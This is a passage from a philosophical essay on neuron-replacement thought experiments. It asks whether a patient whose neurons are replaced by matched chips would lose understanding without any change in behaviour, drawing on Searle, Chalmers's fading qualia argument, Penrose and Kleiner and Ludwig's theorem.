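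But the surgeons might do better by studying the cell at work. They would notice that it fires at 6 after certain sequences of signals, and they could program the chip to add the missing 4 itself. The chip would then send the right signals whether or not the patient understood anything. So even if interactionism is true, her behaviour might not reveal the loss of understanding.

This method works only if the earlier signals determine the extra push, or at least its probability. If understanding followed no rule that the surgeons could state in terms of those signals, they could not program a chip to imitate its effect. They could then match the neuron only by building a device that understanding could push in the same way. That device would behave normally only while the patient still had some understanding to push it.

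### Understanding as a by-product

Epiphenomenalists think that the brain causes experience and that experience causes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) describes how Thomas Huxley and William James illustrated this view. Huxley, who held it, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to drive the train. James, who rejected it, compared them to a shadow that has no effect on the traveller's steps.

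The main argument for the view is that if physical events have sufficient physical causes, the mind is not physical, and events do not regularly have two separate causes, then the mind has no physical effects. This seems to conflict with everyday experience, but experience can mislead us about causes. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. When people touch a hot stove, they pull their hand away before they feel any pain, so pain does not cause that movement, even though we might have thought it did. Pain could still cause other movements.

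Many people find epiphenomenalism absurd, and it also threatens our knowledge of our own minds. If pain does not cause anyone to say "I am in terrible pain", it seems that people would say it even if they felt nothing. Epiphenomenalists reply that one brain event causes both the pain and the words. So the person would not have said the words without the pain, which may be enough to make the words trustworthy.

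This reply works less well for the patient. It relies on a regular link between brain events and experiences, and replacing her neurons might break that link. Her devices could then cause her to say "I understand you" without causing any understanding. Her words are a sign of understanding only if the laws that connect brain events with experience also apply to the devices.

James raised a related problem. If pleasure and pain have no effects, it is surprising that people generally enjoy eating and dislike burns. Natural selection could not have produced this pattern, because people who enjoyed burns and disliked eating would have behaved the same way and had just as many children. Epiphenomenalists can answer that pleasure is whatever feeling comes from the brain's reward system. Natural selection could then have linked that system to useful activities because of what its neurons do.

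Nothing similar rules out a mismatch between the patient's words and her understanding. She might turn down the sugar while understanding nothing, or while having the experience of understanding a question about the weather. She would say the same thing in either case, because her experience has no effect on her speech. Epiphenomenalism allows these mismatches but does not predict them. If the laws of nature link experience to the organisation of a brain, as Chalmers believes, her devices would preserve her experience even if it had no effects.

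### Searle's account

Searle wrote in *The Problem of Consciousness* that processes in neurons cause conscious states, and that these states are themselves higher-level features of the brain. He compared them to the liquidity of water. The behaviour of the molecules makes water liquid, but no single molecule is liquid.

Searle thought that a feature could come entirely from a system's parts and still have effects. The solidity of a piston comes entirely from its molecules, but a car engine would not run if its pistons were as soft as butter. In a 2002 essay, published in Portuguese as *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades* (Searle, 2014), he granted that consciousness has no causal powers beyond those of the neurons underneath it. He denied that this made consciousness an epiphenomenon, since solidity has no causal powers beyond those of the molecules either.

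Kim applied the exclusion argument to Searle's view in a 1995 critique, translated into Portuguese as *Causação Mental no “Naturalismo Biológico” de Searle* (Kim, 2014). Suppose that the patient's understanding causes her decision to refuse. According to Searle, activity in her neurons also causes that decision, so the decision has two sufficient causes, as does every other mental event that has a mental cause. Searle had pointed out that we can explain one event at several levels. Kim agreed, but said that this did not show how all the causal relations could hold at once. He concluded that Searle had insisted that mental causation was an obvious fact without explaining it. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* makes a stronger charge in its abstract, that on Searle's assumptions consciousness has "no interesting causal role" in the physical world.

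The piston example is a good answer to part of this. A piston's solidity is just the way its molecules hold one another in place, so it is not a separate cause competing with them. A full description of the molecules includes the solidity. But Searle thought consciousness was different, because a complete description of the brain from the outside would leave out what its states are like for the person who has them. A piston has no experiences, so the example cannot show whether experience affects the patient's behaviour.

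The piston analogy also raises a problem for Searle's view of chips. Suppose engineers replaced each of the piston's molecules with a tiny device that pushed and pulled on its neighbours exactly as the molecule had. The piston would still be solid. If understanding were related to neurons as solidity is to molecules, replacing neurons with devices that affected one another in the same way would preserve understanding. Searle could reply that solidity, unlike understanding, consists in how the parts affect one another. But the more he relies on that difference, the less the analogy helps him show that consciousness has effects.

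Searle has a better defence if consciousness is a biological process. It would then be a cause of what living people do, and chips could produce the same behaviour without it. He came close to this view when he wrote that consciousness is nothing but a neurobiological process. But he insisted that the process is irreducibly subjective, and he did not explain how its subjectivity helps make a neuron fire.

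### Blindsight

One way to try to settle the matter is to study people who have lost awareness of something and see what else they have lost. The best-known cases involve blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, can leave people blind in part of their visual field. Some of them can still respond to things there that they say they cannot see.

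In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a man known as DB, who had lost most of his sight on the left after brain surgery. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point towards lights that he said he did not see. Another man, TN, had lost his visual cortex on both sides of the brain after two strokes. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked down a cluttered corridor without his stick and avoided every obstacle, although he was not aware of seeing any.

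These abilities have limits. The patients often need urging to guess, and they are usually poor at recognising objects. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested a third man, GY, in 2007. On each of 200 trials, he said whether a faint pattern had appeared in his blind area and then bet a small or a large sum on his answer. He was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. But he placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers, so he won less than he could have. He bet much more successfully when the pattern appeared in the sighted part of his visual field.

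The damage to GY's cortex removed neural activity as well as awareness, so the result does not show that conscious sight is what lets people rely on what they see. Each of the four answers can explain it. An identity theorist can say that the missing activity was the awareness, and a functionalist that it realised the awareness. An interactionist can say that without awareness to act on them, GY's neurons no longer make him bet with confidence. An epiphenomenalist can say that the missing activity used to cause both the awareness and the confident bets, as low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to remove the awareness without changing the activity, and nobody knows how to do that.

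The patients' remaining abilities are also hard to interpret. Some signals from the eyes bypass the primary visual cortex and reach other parts of the brain, so the patients' guesses probably come from different processing, not from ordinary visual processing without the experience. The patients may also have some faint awareness. GY sometimes reported feeling that something had happened in his blind area, and a cautious person who sees very little may say he sees nothing and bet accordingly.

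The patient's devices still send all their signals, so if someone asked her to bet on whether her sister had mentioned sugar, she would bet as confidently as she would with a healthy brain.

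## The argument that losing understanding would change behaviour

Gordon Swobe agreed with Searle that programmed devices understand nothing. But he also thought that neurons behave as they do partly because of conscious experience, so he did not expect such devices to copy that behaviour. If he was right, surgeons could never replace a patient's neurons with perfect stand-ins and leave her talking normally but understanding nothing.

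### The debate on the mailing list

In *Wernicke's aphasia and the CRA* (Chinese Room argument), Papaioannou (2009) expected a brain to keep both its behaviour and its consciousness if matched electronic devices replaced its neurons one at a time. Another member of the list, writing as The Avantguardian, objected that this treats neurons as interchangeable, when replacing your neurons one by one with Swobe's might make you more like Swobe.

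Papaioannou answered that one person's neurons might well not be equivalent to another's, just as quail neurons seem not to be equivalent to chicken neurons. A proper replacement might have to copy a cell down to its molecules. He thought a computer model could do this with enough computing power, unless something in the brain was "fundamentally non-computable".

Swobe at first thought the effect might be mild. On Christmas Eve he suggested to Papaioannou that the surgeons might replace only a neuron's nucleus, or only the DNA inside the nucleus. He thought that the less a person's brain depended on programs, the more apparent his intentionality would be to him. Someone whose neurons were programmed throughout might become "somewhat dim" but keep his grip on reality.

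It is unclear what the programs in these half-natural cells are supposed to get wrong. If an artificial nucleus made the cell produce the same proteins at the same times, the rest of the cell would work as before. If it made the cell produce the wrong proteins, a biologist could explain the patient's dimness without mentioning intentionality.

Four days later the two men argued about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy. Papaioannou supposed, for the sake of argument, that consciousness depends on them, and argued that the devices would then have to simulate what mitochondria do, or they would not behave like neurons. Swobe thought this was contradictory because, on Searle's view, a program that simulates the mitochondria will not produce consciousness, and neurons without consciousness will not behave normally. He said the thought experiment would make more sense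 as a test of epiphenomenalism, which Searle rejected.

Swobe also thought artificial neurons were too speculative to prove anything. Nobody knew what had happened in George Foreman's brain when Muhammad Ali knocked him out, so nobody knew what a device would have to reproduce. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have designed such a device. But Papaioannou claimed only that if the devices have the right input-output functions, the rest of the brain will respond as usual. We can accept that without knowing how to build the devices.

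### Four claims about the patient

Swobe's argument depends on a claim that he did not state. Consider these four:

1. Each device has the same input-output function as the neuron it replaced.
2. The patient does not understand her sister's question.
3. In a healthy brain, understanding affects what neurons do.
4. Nothing that lacks understanding could have all the effects on neurons that understanding has.

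The first three can all be true. Suppose her understanding used to make a certain neuron fire when her sister mentioned sugar, and a chip now fires at the same moment because of some other process inside it. Then her understanding once had an effect that now continues without it.

The contradiction appears only with the fourth claim, the no-substitute claim, that nothing without understanding could have the effects that understanding had. If understanding affected the neurons, and matched devices send exactly the same signals, then something in the new brain has those effects. So the patient still understands her sister.

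Since the four claims contradict one another, everyone must reject at least one. Swobe rejected the claim that the devices match. Someone who applies Chalmers's reasoning to understanding will deny that the patient has lost it, and an epiphenomenalist will deny that it ever affected her neurons. Searle has to reject the no-substitute claim, because he thought consciousness normally helps to cause behaviour but also described a patient whose behaviour continues after her consciousness has gone.

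The no-substitute claim does not favour Swobe over Papaioannou. It implies that she understands if the devices match, and that they don't match if she understands nothing. Swobe therefore needs an independent reason to think that the devices lack understanding. He relied on Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. But a chip is also a physical object, and Papaioannou asked whether its physical activity might produce a mind even if the program alone could not. Searle had told Pylyshyn that this was an empirical question.

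### Replacing the strip in a thermostat

Swobe argued in *digital simulations, descriptions and copies* (January 2010) that a digital simulation of something that is not digital merely describes it. He said that if you scanned an old-fashioned thermostat and ran the simulation on your computer, the simulation would not regulate the temperature of your room.

Messick (2010), in *The digital nature of thermostats*, replied that a simulated thermostat would control a room's temperature if you connected it to the room. An old thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes and tips a switch that turns the furnace on or off. Engineers could simulate this strip atom by atom on a supercomputer, feed in readings from a silicon temperature sensor, and let the computer operate the switch. They might then notice that all this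 calculation only determines whether the room is colder than the chosen temperature. A small chip could make that comparison instead, as the chip in Messick's thermostat did.

Messick wanted to show that a simulation can do real work, but his example also tests the no-substitute claim. We can make four parallel claims about the patient and the thermostat.

| Claim | Patient | Thermostat with a chip |
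|---|---|---|
| The new part matches the old one | Each device sends what its neuron would have sent | The chip switches the furnace at the same temperatures as the strip did |
| Something is missing | She does not understand | Nothing bends |
| The missing thing used to have effects | Understanding affected her neurons | Bending affected the furnace |
| It has no substitute | Nothing without understanding could have the same effects | Nothing without a bending strip could have the same effects |

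The first three claims are true of the thermostat, but the last is false. So even if understanding affects what neurons do, it does not follow that their work requires it.

A defender of Swobe might say that understanding is more like regulating the temperature than like the strip. Nothing could switch a furnace on and off at the right moments without regulating the temperature, because that is what regulating it means. If understanding is also an ability or a causal role, the no-substitute claim is true by definition. But the chip does regulate the temperature, so by the same reasoning matched devices do understand. Swobe needs understanding to be a process that chips lack, as they lack a bending strip, but that, unlike the strip, nothing else can replace.

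Messick argued that engineers could build an artificial neuron in the same way as the thermostat, with sensors to detect its neighbours' firing, a program to calculate the response, and outputs to pass it on. He pointed out that cochlear implants already turn sound into signals that the brain can use. He also described MN, a man with tetraplegia who had 96 tiny electrodes in his motor cortex. A computer used them to interpret his brain activity well enough for him to open email and move a robotic arm. These cases show that computers can exchange useful signals with living brains, but not that a chip could match any particular neuron. The people using the devices also still relied on their own brains to understand.

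### The best case for the no-substitute claim

Some things in nature have no substitute. If engineers replaced the Sun with a lamp that was just as bright but weighed no more than a mountain, the Earth would leave its orbit. Under the actual laws of nature, only something about as massive as the Sun could have the same gravitational effect.

Understanding might be a basic feature of nature that affects neurons in a way no other process can. Swobe would then have to claim only that the laws of nature rule out a substitute, not that one is inconceivable. This would also help explain why understanding evolved, since no mindless mechanism could have done the same job.

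We know about the Sun's mass because we can measure its effects on planets, but nobody has found a similar effect of understanding on neurons. If any such effect followed a rule, the surgeons could program that rule into the chips, which would then not need to be affected by understanding. The Earth is different because the comparison does not include replacing it with a planet that steers itself.

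The no-substitute claim may also seem plausible because it is hard to believe that a mindless mechanism could produce everything the patient can say. She can joke about sugar, remember that a guest is diabetic, or notice that her sister has picked up the salt by mistake. But each device only has to respond to signals from its neighbours as one neuron would have, and a single neuron does not understand what she says either.

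The best defence of Swobe's view is that no chip could calculate what a neuron would do next. This is why Papaioannou thought the dispute was about computability.

### Whether neurons do anything uncomputable

A function is computable if a fixed, finite set of instructions gives the right answer for every input. Not all functions are computable. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

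Papaioannou argued that if neurons follow computable rules, computing devices can in principle behave like them. On this argument, Swobe must think that something in the physics of neurons is uncomputable. This is almost right, but a chip could also fail because it calculates the right answer too slowly or has no way to deliver it to the neighbouring cells. Cao describes these biological and engineering obstacles, which have nothing special to do with understanding.

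Noise in the brain would not help Swobe's argument either, because a chip can copy a neuron's probabilities. Those probabilities would have to be uncomputable for no chip to be able to copy the neuron.

Papaioannou pointed out that Searle could not defend himself in this way, because he had granted that computers can simulate brains. Papaioannou quoted Searle as saying that a computer could simulate a brain in the same sense that it could simulate the weather, the New York stock market or airline flights over Latin America. Searle thought this followed trivially from Church's thesis, which he took to mean that a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps.

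Searle conceded less than this suggests, since he said only that a computer could simulate the brain under some description. A weather forecast can treat a cubic kilometre of air as a single unit and still simulate the weather, but a replacement neuron has to get every signal right. Church's thesis does not make the answer trivial either, because it concerns what step-by-step procedures can work out and leaves open whether any such procedure describes a neuron exactly.

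In 2013 a list member called Gordon, probably Swobe, conceded more. Leitl (2013), in *Digital Consciousness*, quotes him as saying that the brain's operations are "in principle computable", but that nobody gets wet from simulated rain. Leitl replied that wetness is a sensation, so a person inside the simulation would feel wet. That assumes that simulated people have sensations, which is what Gordon doubted. But Gordon's remark about rain doesn't apply to the patient's devices, which release real neurotransmitters. Anyone who thinks that neurons are computable but that chips cannot understand should expect the patient to go on talking, as Searle described.

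*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) presents another argument that depends on simulation. One of its theorems is that, given a postulate about neuroscience, agents whose behaviour is indistinguishable in principle must have similar levels of consciousness. The paper then argues that anyone who rejects the next step must deny that the brain could be simulated even in principle. Swobe in effect denied this in 2009, but apparently not in 2013.

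### Penrose's uncomputable physics

The best-known person to make that denial is the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he drew on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. According to the theorem, if a set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic is consistent and powerful enough, and a computer could check the proofs, then there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their understanding cannot consist in following the rules.

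The usual reply is that we can see the statement is true only if we know the rules are consistent. If our own reasoning followed a very complicated set of rules, we might be unable to tell whether they were consistent, or even what they were. Gödel's theorem would then apply to us too.

Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that is not computable. According to Papaioannou, Penrose thinks a future theory of quantum gravity will turn out to be uncomputable and to affect processes inside cells. Papaioannou said there was no evidence for this and that most scientists dismissed it, though it was at least consistent.

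Penrose's view still lacks the support it needs. Physicists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity, so we cannot check whether such a theory would be computable, and nobody has shown that quantum gravity affects when neurons fire. Artificial networks have successfully predicted a neuron's spikes, but this does not refute Penrose, because researchers trained those networks on a computer simulation, which was bound to be computable. Recordings from living neurons could not prove him right on their own, because any finite record fits some program, even if that program just stores the whole record. The evidence would have to come from a well-tested physical theory with uncomputable consequences.

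Even then, the no-substitute claim would not follow. Papaioannou imagined putting a hypercomputer, a machine that can calculate what no ordinary computer can, inside each artificial neuron. The artificial neurons could then match the real ones. He concluded that uncomputable physics would refute the view that minds are programs, but would not refute functionalism. He also thought that matching the real neurons would be enough for consciousness. A critic of functionalism will deny this, but must then admit that behaviour might continue without consciousness.

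### Whether weak AI would then be impossible

Papaioannou also claimed that if neurons are uncomputable, neither strong AI nor weak AI is possible. By weak AI he meant a machine that behaves intelligently, whether or not it has a mind. Searle had used the term to mean the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Computers could still serve that purpose even if no model of a neuron is perfect, just as meteorologists learn a great deal from imperfect models of the weather.

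The inference also fails in Papaioannou's sense. A pocket calculator multiplies without copying the neurons of someone who multiplies, and chatbots now hold long conversations on ordinary computers without imitating each cell of anybody's brain. Searle made a related point in a passage that Swobe posted for Papaioannou, saying he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without doing neurophysiology.

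Even if neurons were uncomputable, a matching chip would not be strictly impossible. Any finite list of questions and answers is computable, because a program can store it. Block's list of hour-long conversations is finite, and so is a list of what the patient might say in each. If her neurons were uncomputable, programmers might have no method for discovering what belonged on the list, but a program containing the right answers would still exist. Similarly, if we measured one neuron's signals to some finite precision, a table could cover everything it does in a lifetime, even if the surgeons could find no general rule for it.

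Papaioannou can say that uncomputable neurons would block one route to AI, building a mind by simulating a brain in perfect detail. They would not affect machines that reach intelligent behaviour by another route.

### The surgeon who keeps operating

Swobe did not think his view implied that the patient would collapse. In January 2010 he told Papaioannou that the surgeon would no doubt "find a way to keep the man walking", but that the man would not grasp meaning and each further operation would only make the problem worse.

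Papaioannou asked why the devices would not be functionally identical to neurons. Swobe's story gives no reason, and it does not establish how the patient will talk after all the operations. Suppose the surgeon keeps adjusting the devices until she seems normal. If one device garbles the signals from her sister's question, he might alter another so that she still says "No sugar, thanks". Neither device does what the neuron it replaced did, but their errors cancel out.

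The surgeon has then given up unit-level matching and is aiming for person-level matching. A mismatch between understanding and behaviour is much easier to defend here, because the devices no longer need to work together as her neurons did. He might end up with something closer to Block's conversation machine than to a brain. He also loses the guarantee that unit-level matching provides, so even if she answers 500 test questions well, she may still give an absurd answer to the next one.

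This version of the story also counts against Swobe's argument. If the surgeon can restore her behaviour without restoring her understanding, something without understanding can produce the same behaviour. Swobe could reply that such a patient would always eventually make mistakes that revealed her lack of understanding. But he would then have to explain why no amount of adjustment could fix those mistakes, which would again require him to find something uncomputable. The adjustments might also restore her understanding along with her speech, and the surgeon, who judges only by what she says, could not tell whether they had.

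### Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem

Kleiner and Ludwig's more recent *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023) also starts from the idea that consciousness affects what a system does. It argues that consciousness cannot have such an effect in ordinary computer chips. This argument applies to the patient's understanding only if understanding requires consciousness.

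They call consciousness dynamically relevant if it changes how a system's states develop over time. They explain the idea with a theory that predicts how a car moves when the driver steers, brakes or accelerates. If the theory leaves out the load in the boot, a heavy box will make the car move differently from the prediction, so the load is dynamically relevant. The colour of the seats is not, because it doesn't affect how the car moves.

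For the exact definition, let *R* be a scientific theory that does not mention consciousness, such as a theory of how neurons work. Let *M* be a theory of consciousness that describes the same physical states and adds the experiences that go with them. Write *k*<sub>R</sub> for the course of physical events that *R* predicts, and *k*<sub>M</sub> for the course that *M* predicts from the same starting point. Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to *M*, compared with *R*, if

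*the system is conscious* ⇒ *k*<sub>M</sub> ≠ *k*<sub>R</sub>.

Consciousness is dynamically relevant in fact only if this holds for the true theory of consciousness and at least one such theory *R*.

The other part of the argument concerns how engineers make processors. Before manufacture, they use simulations and formal methods to check that the physics of the design will produce the intended computation. For example, they have to control electrons that leak through the thin insulating layer in a transistor. They then test the finished chips. Kleiner and Ludwig take these checks to guarantee that a chip always computes what its specification requires.

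If consciousness makes a difference to the computation itself, the proof is short:

1. Whenever a system is conscious, its actual computation differs from the one that its specification requires.
2. The actual computation of a verified processor never differs from the one that its specification requires.
3. So a verified processor is never conscious.

But consciousness might act at a lower level, moving some electrons without changing the result of any calculation. To exclude this, Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation, not on its physical details. Suppose a chip is conscious while running some program. The engineers' checks ensure that quantum theory, which does not mention consciousness, also predicts a course of events in which the chip performs the same computation. Since only the computation matters, the chip would be conscious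 then too. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant at the quantum level, no conscious system behaves exactly as quantum theory predicts. This is a contradiction, so the chip is not conscious.

The assumption that only the computation matters is a weak point in the theorem. Someone who thinks consciousness moves electrons has little reason to agree that the electrons' behaviour is irrelevant to whether a chip is conscious, and Searle would certainly not have agreed. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a processor might be conscious because of its physical activity, as Papaioannou suggested to Swobe.

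Dynamical relevance is also a stronger assumption than it seems. Kleiner and Ludwig prove that if consciousness makes neurons behave differently from what a theory of neurons predicts, it must also change what the particles in them do. They treat quantum theory as the lowest-level theory for practical purposes, so if consciousness is dynamically relevant, quantum theory makes wrong predictions about conscious brains.

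Swobe's claim that experience affects neurons does not imply that any prediction of physics is false, because experience could be a brain process that physics already describes. Kleiner and Ludwig say that physicalists can accept dynamical relevance, for instance if consciousness is a cognitive function that unconscious systems lack. But physicalists who think that quantum theory already covers that function must reject dynamical relevance as the theorem defines it.

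They support the assumption with an argument about experiments. Suppose a woman presses a button whenever she consciously sees a picture that appears briefly on a screen. They argue that if her consciousness made no difference to her finger or her brain activity, the results could not support any theory of consciousness. In 2023 they called the reason for accepting dynamical relevance very good, "if not compelling". In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) were more cautious and said they had not established dynamical relevance.

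For the experiments to work, her reports must depend on her experience in some way, but not necessarily in this way. If the experience is a brain process, her finger moves because of that process, as physics would predict. Epiphenomenalists can also treat her reports as evidence, because they think one brain event causes both the experience and the report.

Kleiner and Ludwig consider several objections. Real chips sometimes make errors, which might allow consciousness to affect what they do. They answer that these errors are mostly random, whereas consciousness should make a systematic difference. If a chip uses random numbers, consciousness could influence which outcome occurs without changing the probabilities, but they doubt that this would be enough. They are less sure about quantum computers. Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have proposed that consciousness collapses quantum states, which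 means that it makes a system with several possible outcomes settle on one. If that is right, consciousness might affect what a quantum computer does. The theorem does not apply to brains, because nobody designed them to follow a specification.

The 2024 version also implies, oddly, that if a computer says it is conscious, its consciousness cannot have caused it to say so. If it had, consciousness would be dynamically relevant, and the theorem would then imply that the computer was not conscious. Here too, much depends on whether having an effect means making events depart from what physics predicts. If consciousness were part of the computation, it could help produce the statement while every transistor worked as designed.

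Even if we accept the theorem, it does not support Swobe's prediction about the patient. If consciousness used to cause extra firing in a neuron, the surgeons can include that firing in the replacement chip's specification, as long as it follows a computable rule. The engineers then check that the chip obeys the specification, so it sends every signal the neuron would have sent. According to the theorem, a brain made entirely of such chips would not be conscious, but the patient would still turn down the sugar.

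## Whether someone could lose understanding without being able to tell

If the patient ends up turning down sugar without understanding the question, she must have lost her understanding at some point during the operations. Yet her devices matched her neurons throughout, so she kept telling her surgeons that she understood every word. Chalmers finds such an unnoticed loss so hard to believe that he concludes nothing would be lost. But his argument is about experience, mostly of colour, and it has to work for experience before we can apply it to meaning.

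### The half-replaced man

Chalmers starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show.

1. Suppose the laws of nature allow a functional isomorph of Chalmers that experiences nothing, because it has silicon chips instead of neurons. He calls it Robot.
2. Then there is a series of possible brains between his and Robot's. The first has one chip, the second has two, and so on until no neurons remain. Every brain in the series has the same organisation, so everyone in the series behaves in the same way.
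3. Chalmers has vivid experiences and Robot has none. So at some point either experience vanishes when one more chip goes in, or it fades over many steps.
4. It does not vanish at a single step. If it did, surgeons could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron for one chip, and the laws of nature would contain a jump unlike any we know of.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences and insists that they are vivid. Chalmers calls him Joe.
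6. Rational people whose minds are working normally are not so badly wrong about their own experience.
7. So experience does not fade either, and the assumption in step 1 is false. Robot's experiences are as rich as Chalmers's, and so are Joe's.

In a thought experiment, Joe is at a basketball game. He praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a pale pink. He complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he hears only a distant rumble and feels only a faint twinge. He can sort shades of red as well as anyone, although many of them look the same to him.

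In Joe's case, experience fades and nothing else changes. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but a drowsy person responds less and doesn't believe that she is wide awake. Dogs probably have a poorer experience of colour than we do, but they are also worse at telling colours apart.

Some critics think this is the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so by repeating the step we can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. One version of the replacement argument has this fault. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as a common challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind: one chip makes a negligible difference, so the person's consciousness stays the same, and repeating the step gives a conscious silicon brain. Chalmers, by contrast, allows that each chip might take away a little experience.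 He rejects the cases in the middle because Joe would be so badly wrong about his own experience.

Chalmers thinks we can describe Joe coherently, but that the actual laws of nature very probably don't allow anyone like him. An opponent can accept that Joe is possible, but that makes their view less plausible. Some philosophers want the stronger conclusion that Joe is a contradiction. They think that being noticeable is part of what an experience is, an idea close to Sydney Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge. Chalmers replies that even if Joe were impossible in the strictest sense, we could not know by logic alone that Robot is conscious, because the argument also relies on the fact that human brains produce experience, which we know only from observation.

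### Whether one neuron could make the difference

Step 4 has had less attention than Joe, but it is open to doubt. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides imagines a vase hanging from a rope while someone cuts the rope one fibre at a time, until one more cut sends the vase crashing to the floor. Chalmers's answer to examples like this is that the vase falls quickly but passes through every height on the way down, so the laws of nature contain no jump.

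Sebastián and Martínez made a more precise proposal in 2024, which Mogensen discusses. Let *H* be how vivid a person's experience is, and let *L* stand for the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Suppose vividness changes over time according to

*dH/dt* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>.

Vividness holds steady when the right-hand side is zero. When *L* is 0, vividness can hold steady at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, that steady value falls only to about 0.71. Below −0.25 the only steady value is zero, so losing one more neuron could take a person from fairly vivid experience to none.

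Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think experience follows an equation like this one. He adds that *H* still passes through all the values in between, and that we can't tell from the equation alone whether the fall is fast or slow. This is right, but a fast fall would help Chalmers's opponents, because it is easier to accept that someone could be badly wrong about his experience for a fifth of a second than for the rest of his life.

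Mogensen also doubts that experience blinking on and off would be so bizarre. Some researchers think that ordinary consciousness may come in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps because we would not be conscious during them.

### No room for amazement

Searle's patient seems to offer a way round step 5. He wants to cry out that he is going blind while his voice calmly describes a red object. Unlike Joe, he is right about his own experience, but he can't report it.

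Chalmers replies that a brain with unchanged organisation couldn't support this knowledge. The patient now believes that he can't see, wants to cry out, and is amazed. Unless minds are independent of brains, his brain must differ from that of a man who is calmly enjoying the game. But his remaining neurons can't account for the difference, because they fire just as they did when they supported his ordinary thoughts. The chips can't be supporting the new thoughts either, at least in Searle's view, since his point was that chips might support no thoughts at all.

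Someone might say that the mixture of neurons and chips produces the new thoughts. Chalmers grants that a change of material might conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue. A change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror ..." is much harder to believe. The rule linking brains to thoughts would have to be wildly arbitrary, because the same pattern of activity would produce delight in neurons and despair in a mixture. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if, of all the thoughts the silicon might have caused, the patient got one that correctly described what the silicon had done to him.

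This reply needs unit-level matching, or something close to it. If the surgeons match only the person's outward behaviour, the patient may still be able to notice the loss, because living cells can then fire without affecting speech, like the alarm cell in the three-cell toy brain, and their activity could be the patient's horror. The woman with the failing Wernicke's area could then know that her sister's words had turned into noise, and want to tell her, while a device produced "No sugar, thanks".

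Chalmers would not object, because his principle doesn't apply to a reorganised brain, as he points out about Searle's paralysed patient. It also doesn't apply to Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android, whom Block treats as a "merely superficial functional isomorph of us" (quoted in Pautz and Stoljar, *Introduction*). If Data's inner workings are unlike ours, we can't conclude anything about what Data feels from the argument about Joe.

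### People who deny that they are blind

People with Anton syndrome have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see. This shows that a conscious person can be completely wrong about a large part of their experience, which step 6 seems to rule out.

Chalmers answers that these people are not fully rational. Once someone's way of forming beliefs has broken down, he might believe anything, even that he is Napoleon. But Joe is sensible, thoughtful and draws the same inferences as anyone else. Other people can also discover the mistake of a person with Anton syndrome, because he can't describe what a doctor is holding up, while nobody could discover Joe's.

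According to Mogensen, Block argued in 2023 that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are malfunctioning. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because Joe's brain has the same organisation as a healthy brain. But the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters, so Chalmers can't assume that it is all that matters to being healthy.

I would compare Joe to a car whose fuel gauge works but whose tank sensor has been replaced with a box that always signals "full". The gauge will be wrong even though no part of it is faulty. It hardly matters whether we say the car has a defect, because the driver will run out of petrol either way.

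Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a firmer basis for his assumption about how well people know their own experience. But he thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

The evidence for step 6 is weaker than it looks. Chalmers notes that in every familiar case, rational people can judge their experience fairly well. Vacchablogga's *fading qualia* points out that these cases all involve people made of ordinary human tissue. They support the principle that rational beings made of human tissue are reliable about their experience just as well as they support the principle that all rational beings are, and only the second principle covers Joe.

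No experiment that other people could check would decide between the two principles. Chalmers himself says that if surgeons replaced his neurons with artificial ones, he would report that nothing had changed, whichever principle was true. The wider principle is simpler, but if we choose by simplicity, we could use simplicity to support Chalmers's conclusion directly, without the case of Joe.

If we reject the wider principle and allow that a rational being can be wrong about all its experience because of what it is made of, we need some reason to think that we are not such beings ourselves. Evolution doesn't provide one, since a creature that was wrong about its experience would behave the same way and have just as many offspring. A reader commenting on Mogensen's paper argues similarly that introspection responds only to causal details that a living brain and a simulated one share, so it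 gives the living brain no better reason than the simulated one to believe in its own consciousness.

Vacchablogga concludes that consciousness theorists may have to assume that step 6 is true, because they can't get started without trusting what they know of their own experience. But this is a practical reason to assume it, not evidence that it is true. If a drug company had to assume something about a drug in order to develop it, that would not make the drug safe. A patient deciding whether to have her neurons replaced should want more than such an assumption.

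### Whether introspection would notice

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the argument must be meant to persuade someone who doesn't already believe that Robot is conscious. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, so this person must doubt what Robot says. But Joe says the same things for much the same reasons, and has many of the same chips, so this person needs a reason to trust Joe. We could extend our trust in Chalmers along the series towards Robot, or extend our doubts about Robot back towards Chalmers. The argument gives us no reason to choose one over the other, or to stop at any particular point.

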